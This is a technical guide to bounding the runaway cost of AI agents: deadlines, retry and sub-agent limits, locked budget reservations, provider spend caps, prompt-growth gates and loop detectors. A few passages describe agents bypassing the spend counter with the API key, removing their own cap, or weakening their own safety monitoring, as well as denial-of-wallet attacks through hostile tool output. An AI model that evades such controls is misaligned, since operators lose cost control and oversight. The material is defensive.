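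An operator can also enforce the deadline from outside the harness. Aident's *Claude Code Exceeded USD Budget on Max?* gives a command that ends Claude Code after 600 seconds and caps it at 20 turns. The operating system's `timeout` program keeps the time, so the deadline holds even if Claude Code hangs. In Aident's command, `timeout` sends a signal that a program can ignore, but the `--kill-after` option of `timeout` forces the exit. Neither method stops work the agent has already started on someone else's servers, so the Deep Research job in the previous section needed a deadline on Google's side.

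Time limits are weak against fast loops. The accounting agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, so a ten-minute deadline would still have allowed about 2,500. Time limits can also wrongly stop an agent when the model provider is slow or the agent is waiting for a person's approval. Pausing the clock during an approval prevents the latter, provided the approval request has its own expiry time.

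Retries need a separate limit because they can multiply without adding to the step count. Temporal is software that keeps long workflows running through crashes, and its *LangGraph integration* shows a node with a 30-second timeout and at most three attempts. If the model client inside that node also tries each request three times, one model call can become nine requests, or 90 in a loop that runs the node ten times.

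The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry. Temporal's integration partly enforces this by rejecting a node that also has a LangGraph retry policy, but it can't detect retries in the model client. If several layers must retry, each attempt should count towards one shared limit.

Retries after malformed output should have their own low limit, because the server is working and waiting won't help. A3S Lab's *Runtime Limits* describes a small open-source coding agent with separate limits on rounds of tool calls (50 by default), failures to parse a tool request, and the time each tool may take. A limit on parse failures would stop the LiteRAG planner from endlessly requesting a plan that never parses. It would not stop repeats after a later check rejects a plan that did parse, so the planner needs one limit on all its requests for a plan.

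### Limits on sub-agents

If every agent starts *b* others, level *d* below the main agent contains *b*<sup>*d*</sup> agents. The table uses *b* = 3 and assumes each agent takes 50 steps and reads 2.95 million input tokens, as in the earlier example.

| Level below the main agent | Agents at this level | Total agents so far | Total input tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 million |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 38 million |
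| 3 | 27 | 40 | 118 million |
| 4 | 81 | 121 | 357 million |
| 5 | 243 | 364 | 1.07 billion |

If each agent starts three sub-agents, about two-thirds of all the agents are at the lowest level, so removing that level cuts the total by about two-thirds. Claude Code allowed five levels when it first let sub-agents start their own, according to the release note quoted in rickhigh's *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* now gives a default of three levels, which lowers the maximum in this example from 364 agents to 40.

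A depth limit does not control the width of the tree. If each agent starts ten others, three levels of sub-agents bring the total to 1,111 agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, defaults to a depth of five and five active children per agent (*Nested sub-agents and authentication*). Those two limits alone would permit 3,906 agents, although OpenClaw also limits how many can run at the same time.

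Claude Code allows 20 sub-agents to run at once by default. This slows a runaway tree of sub-agents but doesn't bound it, because a new one can start whenever another finishes, and Anthropic sets no limit on the total number in a session. If each took five minutes, 240 could run in an hour. Resuming a finished sub-agent also bypasses the limit of 20.

These limits disturb legitimate work less than a step cap does, because the task may take longer but doesn't have to fail. Claude Code removes the tool for starting sub-agents at the lowest permitted level, so a sub-agent there does the work itself. When 20 sub-agents are already running, a request for another returns an error with an instruction not to retry, and the main agent can carry on.

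To limit the whole tree of agents, the harness needs one count that every agent shares. For example, it could allow a total of 30 sub-agents per run, including those that have finished and those at any depth. A shared count of steps is stricter because it also limits sub-agents that are resumed or run for unusually long. The harness should add to the count before it starts each step. Otherwise, 20 agents could check the count at the same moment, find one step left, and all take it.

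## Cap spending before each model call

A shared step count limits how much work a group of agents can do, but not what that work costs. In the earlier example of a growing history, step 1 reads 10,000 input tokens, which cost $0.04 at the uncached Claude Opus 5.5 price, and step 200 reads 408,000, which cost $1.63. An operator who can afford to lose $5 on a run therefore needs a cap in dollars as well as in steps. The harness has to apply the dollar cap before it sends each call, while it can still block the call.

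### Alerts, late checks and reservations

A spending alert sends a message when spending passes a set amount but doesn't stop the calls. It helps only if somebody acts on the message before the money is gone.

A check after each call adds the cost of the reply to a running total and refuses the next call once the total reaches the cap. This bounds spending, but the last call can still push the total past the cap, and the excess is called overshoot.

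Before sending a model call, the harness reserves the call's highest likely cost from the remaining balance. If the balance is smaller than that cost, the harness does not send the call, so the provider charges nothing.

Suppose a run has a cap of $5.00 and has spent $4.60. The next prompt is 200,000 tokens long, and the harness allows a reply of up to 20,000 tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the call can cost up to $0.80 + $0.40 = $1.20. The table shows total spending if every call costs its maximum.

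| Control | One agent makes the call | Ten sub-agents make such a call at once |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | $5.80, and the run continues | $16.60, and the run continues |
| Check after the call | $5.80, then the run stops | $16.60, then the run stops |
| Reservation | $4.60 | $4.60 |

Spending reaches $16.60 because all ten sub-agents read the balance before any of their calls has returned. Each finds $0.40 left, which is more than zero, so the harness sends ten calls at $1.20 each.

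### How to reserve the cost of a call

In simplified Python, a reservation looks like this:

```python
def paid_call(budget, prompt, max_output):
    highest = (count_tokens(prompt) * INPUT_PRICE
               + max_output * OUTPUT_PRICE)
    with budget.lock:
        if highest > budget.balance:
            raise LimitReached("money")
        budget.balance -= highest            # reserve
    reply = call_model(prompt, max_output)
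    actual = cost_from_usage(reply.usage)
    with budget.lock:
        budget.balance += highest - actual   # settle
    return reply
```

Suppose the same run has spent only $3.00, so its balance is $2.00. The harness reserves $1.20 and sends the call. The reply is 3,000 tokens long, so the call costs $0.86. The harness returns the unused $0.34, which brings the balance to $1.14.

Another call of the same size could cost up to $1.20, so the function refuses it. The harness could still send the call by lowering the output limit from 20,000 tokens to 17,000, which reduces the maximum cost to exactly $1.14. Most tool calls are far shorter than 17,000 tokens, so the lower limit would rarely cut off a reply.

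The estimate has to use the highest prices that could apply. If the harness uses prompt caching, the cache entry may have expired, and writing the whole prompt back to the cache would cost $5 per million tokens. The call in the example would then need a reservation of $1.40. For calls to GPT-6 Astra with more than 272,000 tokens, the estimate has to include the surcharge for long prompts.

If a call fails, the function above keeps the whole reservation. This is safe after a timeout, because the provider may have processed the request and charged for it, but it is too cautious when the provider clearly rejected the request. For example, according to Google's *Billing*, Google does not charge for Gemini requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error, so the harness can return the reservation immediately.

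Other paid services need reservations too. A search service with a fixed price per query is easy to reserve for. A rented server's cost has no upper limit until someone sets a shutdown time, so the harness should reserve the price of a fixed number of hours and shut the server down when they end.

### Sub-agents that share a balance

The lock in the code matters as much as the estimate. Without it, if a run has spent $3.60 and has $1.40 left, ten sub-agents could each try to make a $1.20 call at the same time. All ten would compare $1.20 with the $1.40 balance before any of them subtracted from it, and all ten would pass. The run would end at $15.60, even though the harness checked the highest cost of every call in advance.

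With the lock, only one sub-agent at a time can compare and subtract. The first reserves $1.20 and leaves $0.20, so the other nine fail the test. The harness holds the lock only for this arithmetic and releases it during the model call, so sub-agents can still work in parallel. If the sub-agents run on several machines, a lock inside one program doesn't protect the balance, so the comparison and subtraction have to be a single operation in a shared database.

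Alternatively, the harness can divide the balance among the sub-agents before they start. This is simple and safe, but it can leave money that no sub-agent can use. If $6.00 is left and ten sub-agents get $0.60 each, none of them can make a $1.20 call, while a shared balance would have paid for five.

Khan's catalogue of overspending includes 11 entries in which agents overdrew a budget together. Khan reproduced the problem with three concurrent sub-agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran each version 30 times. Each call cost $0.00023, and the harness estimated that a call could cost at most $0.00031.

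| Version | Shared cap | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Python, no lock | $0.0006 | 3 | $0.00069 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | $0.0006 | 1 | $0.00023 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | $0.0006 | 0 | $0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | $0.0010 | 3 | $0.00069 | 0 of 30 |

The version without a lock fails every time because the timing is nearly identical in every run, so the test shows how the failure happens but not how often it happens in real programs. Khan also notes that the unlocked version stays within the cap whenever the cap is large enough for all three calls. A developer could easily test it with a cap that large and conclude that it works.

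The locked version allowed one call, although the cap had room for two. Once the first call settled, $0.00037 was left, enough for another reservation. A harness would therefore get more work from the same budget if it made a refused sub-agent wait for outstanding calls to settle instead of refusing it for good.

The Rust versions use a small library that Khan wrote to test whether a programming language can prevent these errors. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value, and the library uses this to reject any program that copies a budget, spends it twice or keeps using it after splitting it between sub-agents. The unlocked program therefore doesn't compile. But the library's caps held no better than those of a correct counter. The locked Python version also stayed within its cap in all 30 runs, and with a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates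 did too. Most agent frameworks are in Python, so for most developers the practical choice is to route every model call through a short, well-tested function with a lock.

### How the controls held up on real models

Khan also compared different kinds of control on a retry loop from a LangGraph bug report, with a cap of $0.0054. The table gives average spending as a percentage of that cap, over about ten runs for each kind of control.

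| Control | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 super-steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check after each call, inside the agent program | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost check after each call, in the LiteLLM gateway | 105% | 168% | 113% |
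| Reservation, Khan's Rust library | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The step caps limited how long a run could go on, but they didn't track its cost. AutoGen's four turns cost a third of the spending cap on one model and nine times the cap on another. In the 1,395% case, CrewAI finished the task without reaching its step limit. An operator who converts a dollar budget into a number of steps has to redo the calculation whenever the model changes.

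The worst average bill was under eight cents, and the percentages are large partly because the cap was half a cent. The same is true of the late checks, which exceeded the cap by part of the cost of one call. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the excess was $0.0037, which is 68% of Khan's cap but less than 0.1% of a $5 cap. A late check is therefore adequate for a single agent whose calls each cost little compared with its budget. It becomes risky when one call can use a large part of the budget, or when many agents call at once.

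The reservation never exceeded the cap, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it achieved its 0% by refusing every call. A run that can't start can't overspend, so this result is little evidence that the method is useful. Khan therefore repeated the comparison with a cap of $0.02. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the reservation and a locked Python counter each allowed one call and refused the second. In a separate set of 160 runs, with sampling settings varied to make the runs more independent, Khan found no overspending and no wrongly refused calls.

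Khan tested only retry loops. The arithmetic should apply to other tasks, but Khan did not test agents that read long documents or many images, for which costs are harder to estimate.

### Estimates that are too high

Because the harness has to reserve the highest likely cost, it usually reserves too much. Khan's default method estimates tokens from the length of the request in bytes and adds a safety margin. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of about 2.5. A version that adjusts its estimates based on earlier calls had a median of 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens first cut the figure to about 1.0–1.1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. That delay hardly matters for an agent whose steps take half a minute.

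Caching widens the gap. Suppose all but 2,000 tokens of the example's 200,000-token prompt are cached, and the reply is 1,000 tokens. The call costs about $0.07, but the harness has to reserve $1.40 in case the cache entry has expired.

For a single agent, over-reservation matters mainly near the cap, because the agent gets the unused part back after every call. Khan ran 40 small tasks with a total budget of $0.05 in Rig, a Rust framework for agents. The harness spent $0.0404 completing 22 tasks and refused the other 18. The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more at the same average price.

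Reservations add up when there are many sub-agents. At Khan's average ratio, ten simultaneous calls that will cost $0.10 each need $6.20 in reservations, so the harness would refuse some of them even if the run had spent none of its $5 budget. Waiting for earlier calls to settle avoids most of these false halts, and so does lowering the output limit, because the harness has to reserve money for every token the model is allowed to write.

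### Estimates and meters that are too low

If the estimate is too low, spending can exceed the cap despite the reservation. In the same comparison, a cruder Python version of Khan's method reserved too little for prompts with tool descriptions and spent 168% of the cap on Claude Haiku 4.5. Khan found that estimates based on byte length could undercount Anthropic's tokens by a factor of up to 1.88 when tools had complicated descriptions, and therefore set the safety margin at 2.

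Reasoning models are harder to budget for because they write hidden text to work through a problem before they answer, and the provider charges for this text as output. Khan says it is 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply, and that the usual limit on output tokens doesn't cover it. If so, the cost estimate has no upper bound, and the harness needs the provider's separate setting for reasoning effort or reasoning tokens. If a provider's output limit does include the hidden tokens, the harness can still reserve the price of the full limit, but the limit has to be generous and most of the reservation will go unused. Developers should check which case applies to each model, because a harness that reserves only enough for the expected visible answer could underestimate the cost by a large factor.

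The harness also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan lists four bug reports from Pydantic AI in which usage figures were missing or wrong. If a program cancels a reply partway through, the final figures may never arrive. When figures are missing, the harness can treat the whole reservation as spent.

Wrong figures are harder to handle. When Khan simulated a provider that reports half of the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap, and spending averaged 13.9% over the cap. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session exceeded its cap, and the average excess was 138%. Comparing the harness's total with the true bill after every three calls reduced that excess to 23%. Real bills often arrive hours later, so an operator could not check them this often, but a daily comparison would still reveal wrong figures before the end of the month.

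### Budgets inside budgets

Dividing a budget among sub-agents leaves money stuck with those that don't need it, while a single shared balance lets one stuck sub-agent spend everything. Nested budgets avoid both problems by setting separate caps for each sub-agent, the run and the account. The harness reserves the cost of every call against all three caps.

| Level | Cap | Spent or reserved | Left |
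|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sub-agent | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Run | $5.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Account, today | $100.00 | $97.00 | $3.00 |

A $1.20 call fits at every level here, so the harness sends it. The run has room for three such calls at once, but the account has room for only two. The sub-agents' caps may add up to more than the run's $5.00 cap, because that cap still applies to their combined spending. Ten sub-agents capped at $2.00 each can share the work unevenly, but together they can't spend more than $5.00.

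*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experimental runtime that organises agents this way. The runtime counts each call's usage against the agent that made the call, its parent, and so on up to the first agent. A sub-agent therefore can't gain resources by starting another.

Agent libOS distinguishes a quick check, which rejects a call that can't fit the budget but sets no budget aside, from a reservation, which does set budget aside and is recorded in lasting storage. If the harness crashes during a call, it can find the reservation when it restarts. It releases the reservation if it can establish that the call never started. If the call may have gone out and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum.

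But Agent libOS limits calls and tokens, not money. It also counts a model call and its automatic retries as one call, and Zhang warns that its counters don't match the provider's bill. An operator who wants a dollar cap would need to add prices and count each retry. Zhang mainly tested whether the system enforced permissions, so the results don't show how well its budgets would work on runaway agents.

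### Detect abnormal prompt growth

A spend cap stops an expensive run only when most of the money is gone. Prompt size can give an earlier warning, because each token added to the history is billed again on every later call. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who exploit this to run up someone else's bill, known as a denial-of-wallet attack. The attacker controls a service that the agent already uses and makes it return long results that encourage further calls. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session.

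The proposed defence consists of four gates in the harness, which act before it sends the history back to the model. The researchers tried strict, moderate and relaxed settings. These are the moderate ones:

| Gate | The harness stops the run when |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | Input passes 20,000 tokens in one call or 50,000 in the session |
| Prompt growth | The prompt grows abnormally between two calls |
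| Tool use | The agent passes 5 tool rounds in a row, 3 tool calls in one round or 15 in total |
| Cost | Spending passes $0.10 |

The growth gate stops the run if the prompt has grown by more than 10,000 tokens since the previous call. It also stops the run if that growth exceeds both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first prompt. The 2,000-token minimum prevents an ordinary search result from tripping the gate when the first prompt is tiny.

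Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the four gates together stopped all of them under each of the three settings. The growth gate usually acted first. Without it, most of the attacks they examined ran for several more calls and cost at least four times as much before another gate stopped them. A plain limit of 20,000 tokens per prompt stopped the same types of attack without any false alarms, but it took until the fifth call on average, instead of the second or third. The cost gate checks spending after each call, so it can let one excess call through, which reserving the money beforehand would prevent.

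The growth gate tripped on only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs, both of which had very short first prompts. That rate may not hold for coding agents. In the earlier example, opening the 20,000-token log file would trip the gate at the moderate setting but not at the relaxed setting, which allows 50,000. Even without the log file, the example's prompt exceeds the moderate size limit at step 7. The tool-use gate interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. When the researchers made that gate depend on prompt growth, it interrupted none of them, but the $0.10 cost gate still stopped seven.

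These settings therefore suit short tasks with external tools. For longer work, the harness could react to sudden growth by shortening the new tool result instead of stopping the run. In a separate test, keeping full results cost 21–36% more than summarising or deleting them. On 12 tasks that needed earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with another. When the harness deleted the results, agents succeeded on 2 with each provider.

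### What the providers enforce

Model providers can limit spending on their own servers, where a bug in the harness can't bypass the limit. The limits they offer have changed over time. Willison (2024) welcomed a new monthly limit for OpenAI projects. According to OpenAI's settings page, OpenAI would reject further requests once a project reached the limit. Later, a user reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that these limits now only sent notifications.

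OpenAI now offers both. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a monthly limit blocks requests only if the operator turns on "Enforce a hard limit". An operator who set a limit some years ago should check whether that option is on. The table compares OpenAI's limit with those described in Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google's billing rules for the Gemini API (its service for calling its models), and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

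| Provider | What stops calls | Scope | Known delays and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hard limit, if turned on | Organisation or project, monthly | Spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Anthropic | A cap for each customer tier, and lower limits that the customer sets | Organisation or workspace, monthly | A limit on the default workspace may not stop Anthropic's hosted agents |
| Google, Gemini API | Project cap and account tier cap | Project or billing account, monthly | Delay of up to about 10 minutes; long agent sessions can exceed the project cap |
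| Google Cloud | Spend cap | One service in one project, monthly | Not instantaneous; calls in progress finish, and running servers and storage still cost money |

All these caps are monthly, and none applies to a single run. If a project has a $500 cap, one stuck agent can use it up in an afternoon, and the provider then refuses requests from every other agent in the project until the next month or until somebody raises the cap. Giving each important agent its own project or workspace limits the damage.

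The default caps are also too high to protect a small customer. Anthropic's tiers allow $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month, and the cap for Google's highest tier ranges from $20,000 to $100,000 or more. Customers have to set lower limits themselves.

A ten-minute delay may be harmless or expensive, depending on how fast the agent spends. At the accounting agent's rate, it would cost more than $8,000. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says that the customer pays for spending during the delay. The exception for agent sessions matters even more, because a session that runs for hours on Google's servers is the kind of job that went wrong in the Deep Research case.

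Google Cloud's caps use estimated list prices, so they are faster than its billing reports but ignore discounts. If a customer has a large discount, the cap may halt work before the real bill reaches it. After someone manually lifts a cap, it stays off for the rest of the month unless they also raise the amount. Doing both is safer when a legitimate job needs to finish, because the cap can then trip again.

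Khan describes AWS budget actions that withdraw access to a service when an account reaches its threshold, and also mentions per-session limits on Bedrock, the AWS service for calling models. The data behind AWS's budget alerts can be up to a day old. If budget actions rely on the same data, they could come too late to stop a fast loop, so operators should test them with a small amount first.

Some agent products have their own spending controls. Anthropic lets customers of Claude Tag, which people use from Slack, set monthly spending limits for the organisation and for individual channels, with warnings at 75% and 90% of the organisation's limit. A channel limit is closer to a cap on one agent's work, but it still covers a month of tasks.

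The harness also has to recognise the errors these caps produce. OpenAI's hard limits and Anthropic's tier caps return error 429, the same code providers use when a program sends requests too quickly. Many programs respond to a 429 by waiting and trying again. Once a spending cap is reached, those retries can fail for the rest of the month, so the harness should read the detailed error code and stop if a cap caused the error.

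### A balance that refills itself

An account with $100 of prepaid credit can't lose much more than $100, unless it reloads automatically. With Google's prepaid plan for the Gemini API, all the account's keys stop working when the credit runs out, though a short delay can leave the balance slightly negative. Google also offers automatic reloading, and recommends it to customers who want to avoid interruptions.

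Suppose the account buys another $100 of credit whenever its balance falls below $30, as in Google's example. An agent gets stuck on Friday evening and spends $50 an hour. The account reloads about every two hours, and by Monday evening the agent has spent $3,600. The balance never reaches zero, so the prepaid credit limit doesn't stop the agent. Checking the account balance before each call wouldn't stop it either, because the balance would nearly always cover the next call. The harness should instead compare the run's total spending with a fixed cap.

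Google's plan lets the operator set a monthly limit on automatic reloads. With a $300 limit, the account would reload three times and then stop, so the stuck agent could spend at most $300 plus the credit already there. Manual credit purchases don't count towards the limit. Automatic reloading is still useful for an account that serves customers at night, as long as the operator sets the monthly limit to an amount they can afford to lose.

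### Keep the counter out of the agent's reach

A spend cap works only if every paid call goes through it. If an agent can run shell commands and read the provider's API key, it can write a script that calls the model directly, perhaps just to process a batch of files quickly, and the harness's counter won't include those calls. The key and the counter should be kept in the harness or a separate gateway, so that the agent has to request model calls instead of making them itself.

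The counter shouldn't go in the tools either, because a tool has no access to what the rest of the run has spent. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public tool servers and related software that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and found only one that limited cost. The omission is less negligent than it sounds. When the researchers reported their findings, the maintainers of the protocol's Python toolkit replied that limiting what goes back to the model is the job of the application that runs the agent.

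The authority to raise the cap needs the same protection. Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* describes a request that lets a program overwrite an existing spending limit, though the feature is still in early access for organisations and workspaces. This is useful to a company that manages hundreds of workspaces, but an agent with the credential for this request could remove its own cap while trying to finish its task, without intending to cheat. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring.

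Telling the model how much money is left can still help it finish the most important work first. The harness should send this figure for information only, and keep the actual balance where neither the model's output nor a tool's result can change it.

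## Detect repeated actions

If an agent repeats itself, the harness can often stop it after a few identical calls, long before it reaches a spending cap. The harness needs a definition of "the same call" and a limit on how many to allow. Successful agents repeat themselves too, so both choices also determine which healthy runs the harness interrupts.

### Give each step a signature

The harness already has the tool's name, its arguments and the observation. It can reduce them to a signature, a short value that comes out the same whenever two steps are the same:

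```python
def signature(call, observation):
    action = (call.tool, normalise(call.arguments))
    result = remove_volatile(observation)
    return digest(action), digest(result)
```

Here `digest` is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a short code that is always the same for equal texts and practically never the same for different ones. Hashing a 20,000-token log file takes less than a millisecond, and the harness keeps only 64 bytes per step, so this stage uses almost no time or memory compared with a model call.

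The `normalise` function removes differences in the arguments that don't change what the tool does. The coding-agent library vtcode-core treats ".", "./" and an empty path as the same folder. It also maps several names for the same file-reading option to one name, so switching between them doesn't prevent a match.

Observations need similar treatment, because many tools add a time or a process number to otherwise identical results. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, that agent compares the status, exit code and output of shell commands, and ignores the duration and process number.

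Ignoring too many arguments when comparing tool calls can also cause false alarms. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* describes a toolkit that lets the developer choose which arguments to compare for each tool. In one example, two shell calls count as the same only if both the command and the folder match. A harness that ignored the folder would raise an alarm when an agent ran the same tests in ten different packages.

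### Count matches and look for cycles

The next stage compares the latest signature with recent ones:

```python
WINDOW, LIMIT = 8, 3

def same_step(history):
    return history[-WINDOW:].count(history[-1]) >= LIMIT

def cycle(history):
    for length in (2, 3, 4):
        tail = history[-length * LIMIT:]
        if (len(tail) == length * LIMIT
                and tail == tail[:length] * LIMIT):
            return True
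    return False
```

`same_step` trips when the latest signature occurs three times in the last eight steps. `cycle` trips when the agent runs the same sequence of two, three or four steps three times in a row. Together they compare a few dozen short codes per step, which takes microseconds.

In the earlier alternating loop, an agent keeps applying and reverting an edit and runs a test after each change. Each step recurs every four steps, so it appears only twice in any eight-step window, and `same_step` never trips. `cycle` trips at step 12. With a nine-step window, `same_step` would catch this loop at step 9, but a wider window also includes more legitimate repeats.

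For example, an agent may try three different edits and get the same test failure each time. `same_step` trips on the third failure, but `cycle` doesn't, because the edits differ. A harness can therefore allow more repeats of a single step than of a whole cycle.

Small changes in the threshold or window size can decide whether ordinary debugging trips the rule. Suppose an agent alternates between editing a file and running the same tests. The tool-loop-guard example on docs.rs trips when a call occurs more than three times in the last eight, and it compares only the tool and its arguments. Four of the agent's last eight calls are test runs, so the guard trips even if more tests pass each time.

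The coding agent Crush's *loop_detection.go* detects a loop when the same signature occurs more than five times in ten steps. An agent that runs the same tests five times in those ten steps can therefore continue. But an agent that alternates endlessly between two actions also repeats each one only five times in ten steps, so the rule misses that loop.

Parallel calls need a separate rule. If a model requests five identical calls at once, OpenRouter counts them as one, because the model has not yet received a result that could have changed its next step.

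### Match reworded calls and repeated text

Exact matching misses an agent that keeps rewording the same search. The harness can instead divide the number of words two searches share by the number of different words across both. "Time zone warning source" and "time zone warning origin" share three of five words, which gives 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, they count as the same search.

Comparing the words in a search with those in the previous seven takes very little time, but it can flag a search that may be a sensible next step, such as "time zone warning tests". The harness can avoid some of these false alarms by also requiring the searches to return the same result, such as an empty list. A model that compares meanings would also match synonyms, but it adds a model call to each search and still needs a threshold.

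Another method is to count all searches toward one limit, however they are worded. lean_ctx's *loop_detection.rs* does this, and includes shell commands such as `grep` and `find`. This catches forty reworded searches, but it would also interrupt an agent that had good reason to search a large code base that many times.

A model can get stuck within a single reply too, writing the same phrase until it reaches the output limit. Rules about tool calls can't catch this, because the model never gets to its next call. A simple check counts every stretch of 50 characters and trips when one occurs ten times:

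```python
def repeated_text(reply, size=50, limit=10):
    pieces = Counter(reply[i:i + size]
                     for i in range(len(reply) - size + 1))
    return max(pieces.values(), default=0) >= limit
```

The harness should run this check while the reply is still arriving, so it can cut the reply off. Checking takes more work as the reply gets longer, so it would check every few hundred characters and keep the counts between checks.

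Some correct answers are repetitive. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a bug report for the code editor Cursor, a user asked for an internet address in binary and the editor cut off the answer in a long run of zeros. The function above would make the same mistake after 59 zeros, and such an address can contain 64 in a row. The loop detector from Vybestack (2025) records whether text is inside a code block, presumably because code and data often repeat, but this helps only if the model puts the data in a code block.

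### A trace of fourteen calls

In this invented run, an agent fixes a date parser, waits for a build, and then gets stuck on a warning. Each rule trips when it matches three times within eight calls.

| Call | Tool and arguments | Observation | Rule that trips |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | `run_tests()` | 12 failed | |
| 2 | `edit(parser.py, change A)` | Saved | |
| 3 | `run_tests()` | 5 failed | |
| 4 | `edit(parser.py, change B)` | Saved | |
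| 5 | `run_tests()` | All passed, build 7 started | Same call: false alarm |
| 6 | `build_status(7)` | 40 of 90 files compiled | |
| 7 | `build_status(7)` | 75 of 90 files compiled | |
| 8 | `build_status(7)` | Finished with 1 warning | Same call: false alarm |
| 9 | `read_log(until="14:02:10")` | Unknown time zone | |
| 10 | `read_log(until="14:02:16")` | Unknown time zone | |
| 11 | `read_log(until="14:02:21")` | Unknown time zone | Same call and observation, ignoring times: correct |
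| 12 | `search("time zone warning source")` | No matches | |
| 13 | `search("source of time zone warning")` | No matches | |
| 14 | `search("time zone warning origin")` | No matches | Similar searches with the same observation: correct |

A rule that compares only the tool and its arguments raises two false alarms and misses both loops. One false alarm would have stopped the agent just as the tests passed. Comparing the observation as well removes the false alarms, because the test results and the build status keep changing. But the rule still misses the log loop, because the model supplies a new time on every call.

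Ignoring the times catches that loop at call 11. The rule compares observations as well as arguments, so a new log entry would prevent a match. If it compared only arguments, it could mistake rereading a log for a loop, though rereading one later is often useful. `remove_volatile` has to remove only times. If it deleted every number, "40 of 90 files" and "75 of 90 files" would match and the build would appear to have stopped.

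Only the similarity rule catches the searches. Three failed searches are weak evidence of a runaway agent, so a warning at call 14 would be reasonable, but a halt probably would not. The cycle rule doesn't trip in this trace because no sequence occurs three times.

### What deployed detectors count

*Stuck Detector* documents the detection rules of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, combines counting rules with checks by a model. It looks for five identical calls in a row, comparing only the tool's name and arguments, according to koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, which copies part of Gemini CLI's design.

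| Detector | Repeated calls | Alternation between two calls | Other trip conditions | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 4 with the same result, or 3 that return errors | 6 cycles | 3 messages in a row without progress; repeated errors from a full context | Yes |
| OpenClaw | Warns at 10, blocks at 20 if the results match | Warns at 10 calls, blocks at 20 without progress | 10 calls to a tool that doesn't exist; 30 repeats of any kind without progress; 3 identical steps after context compression | Only the rule for context compression |
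| Gemini CLI | 5 in a row, whatever the result | None among its counting rules | Repeated text; a model's judgement from turn 40 | Yes |
| OpenRouter | Refuses the call at 3, ends the run at 6 | No separate rule | Repeated text | No |

The OpenHands rule for four identical calls treats two actions as identical only if they also contain the same thought, the text in which the model explains what it is about to do. An agent that runs the same failing command with a new explanation each time can therefore escape the rule. Leaving the thought out of the comparison would fix this, and most legitimate repeats still wouldn't trigger the rule because their results differ.

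OpenRouter has a different weakness, which is that its count of repeated calls with the same inputs doesn't reset when the model calls other tools in between. At the recommended settings, the harness would refuse the third test run in the trace, even though the agent had edited the code before each rerun. Developers can exempt tools from the count. OpenRouter's example exempts a tool that checks a job's status, but a coding agent's test command needs an exemption too.

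OpenClaw has a separate rule for polling, in which an agent repeatedly checks on a slow job. In *feat*, the code change that added these detectors, akramcodez and gumadeiras tested the rule. The harness let an agent continue past 20 checks if each one returned new output, but blocked the twenty-first if the output stayed the same.

Jobs that run for a long time without printing anything can still trip the rule. Under the schedule recommended in the same change, an agent waits 5, 10 and 30 seconds after the first three checks without output, and a minute after each later one. It reaches its twenty-first check after almost 18 minutes, so a build that prints nothing for longer would trip the rule. An agent that checked every five seconds instead would reach the limit in under two minutes. A tool that returns only when the job finishes would avoid the problem, but it would need a timeout.

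That version let other repeated calls continue with warnings until 30 had returned the same result. OpenClaw's current documentation describes a block at 20. This is still five times OpenHands's limit of four, but the extra calls are often cheap. If an agent gets stuck at step 100 of the earlier 200-step example, the 16 extra steps cost about $0.87 with caching and $14.40 without. When calls are cheap and have no lasting effects, a high limit gives the agent more time to recover at little cost. If each call sends an email or orders a server, even four repeats are too many.

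OpenClaw leaves most of its detector off by default and advises that the best models rarely need it. The exception is a guard that switches on after context compression and halts the run after three identical steps. Compression can remove the record of what the agent has already tried, so the model may start the same loop again. Repeating an earlier call once can be reasonable after compression, for example to reread a file that the summary left out, but making the same call three times in a row gains nothing.

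### Reports of false alarms

Gemini CLI users have reported false alarms that a signature rule would have avoided. In LyalinDotCom's report, *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, the agent ran one slow search through a large code base, and the program displayed a loop warning while the agent was still waiting for that command to finish.

Other false alarms came from the check in which a model reads the recent steps and judges whether the agent is stuck. *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) reports that this check flagged legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files. The model saw only the recent steps, not the user's request, so it could not tell that the user had asked for repetitive work. Its instructions were also vague and did not tell it to compare arguments, so edits to twenty different files could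 look like twenty repeats of one edit.

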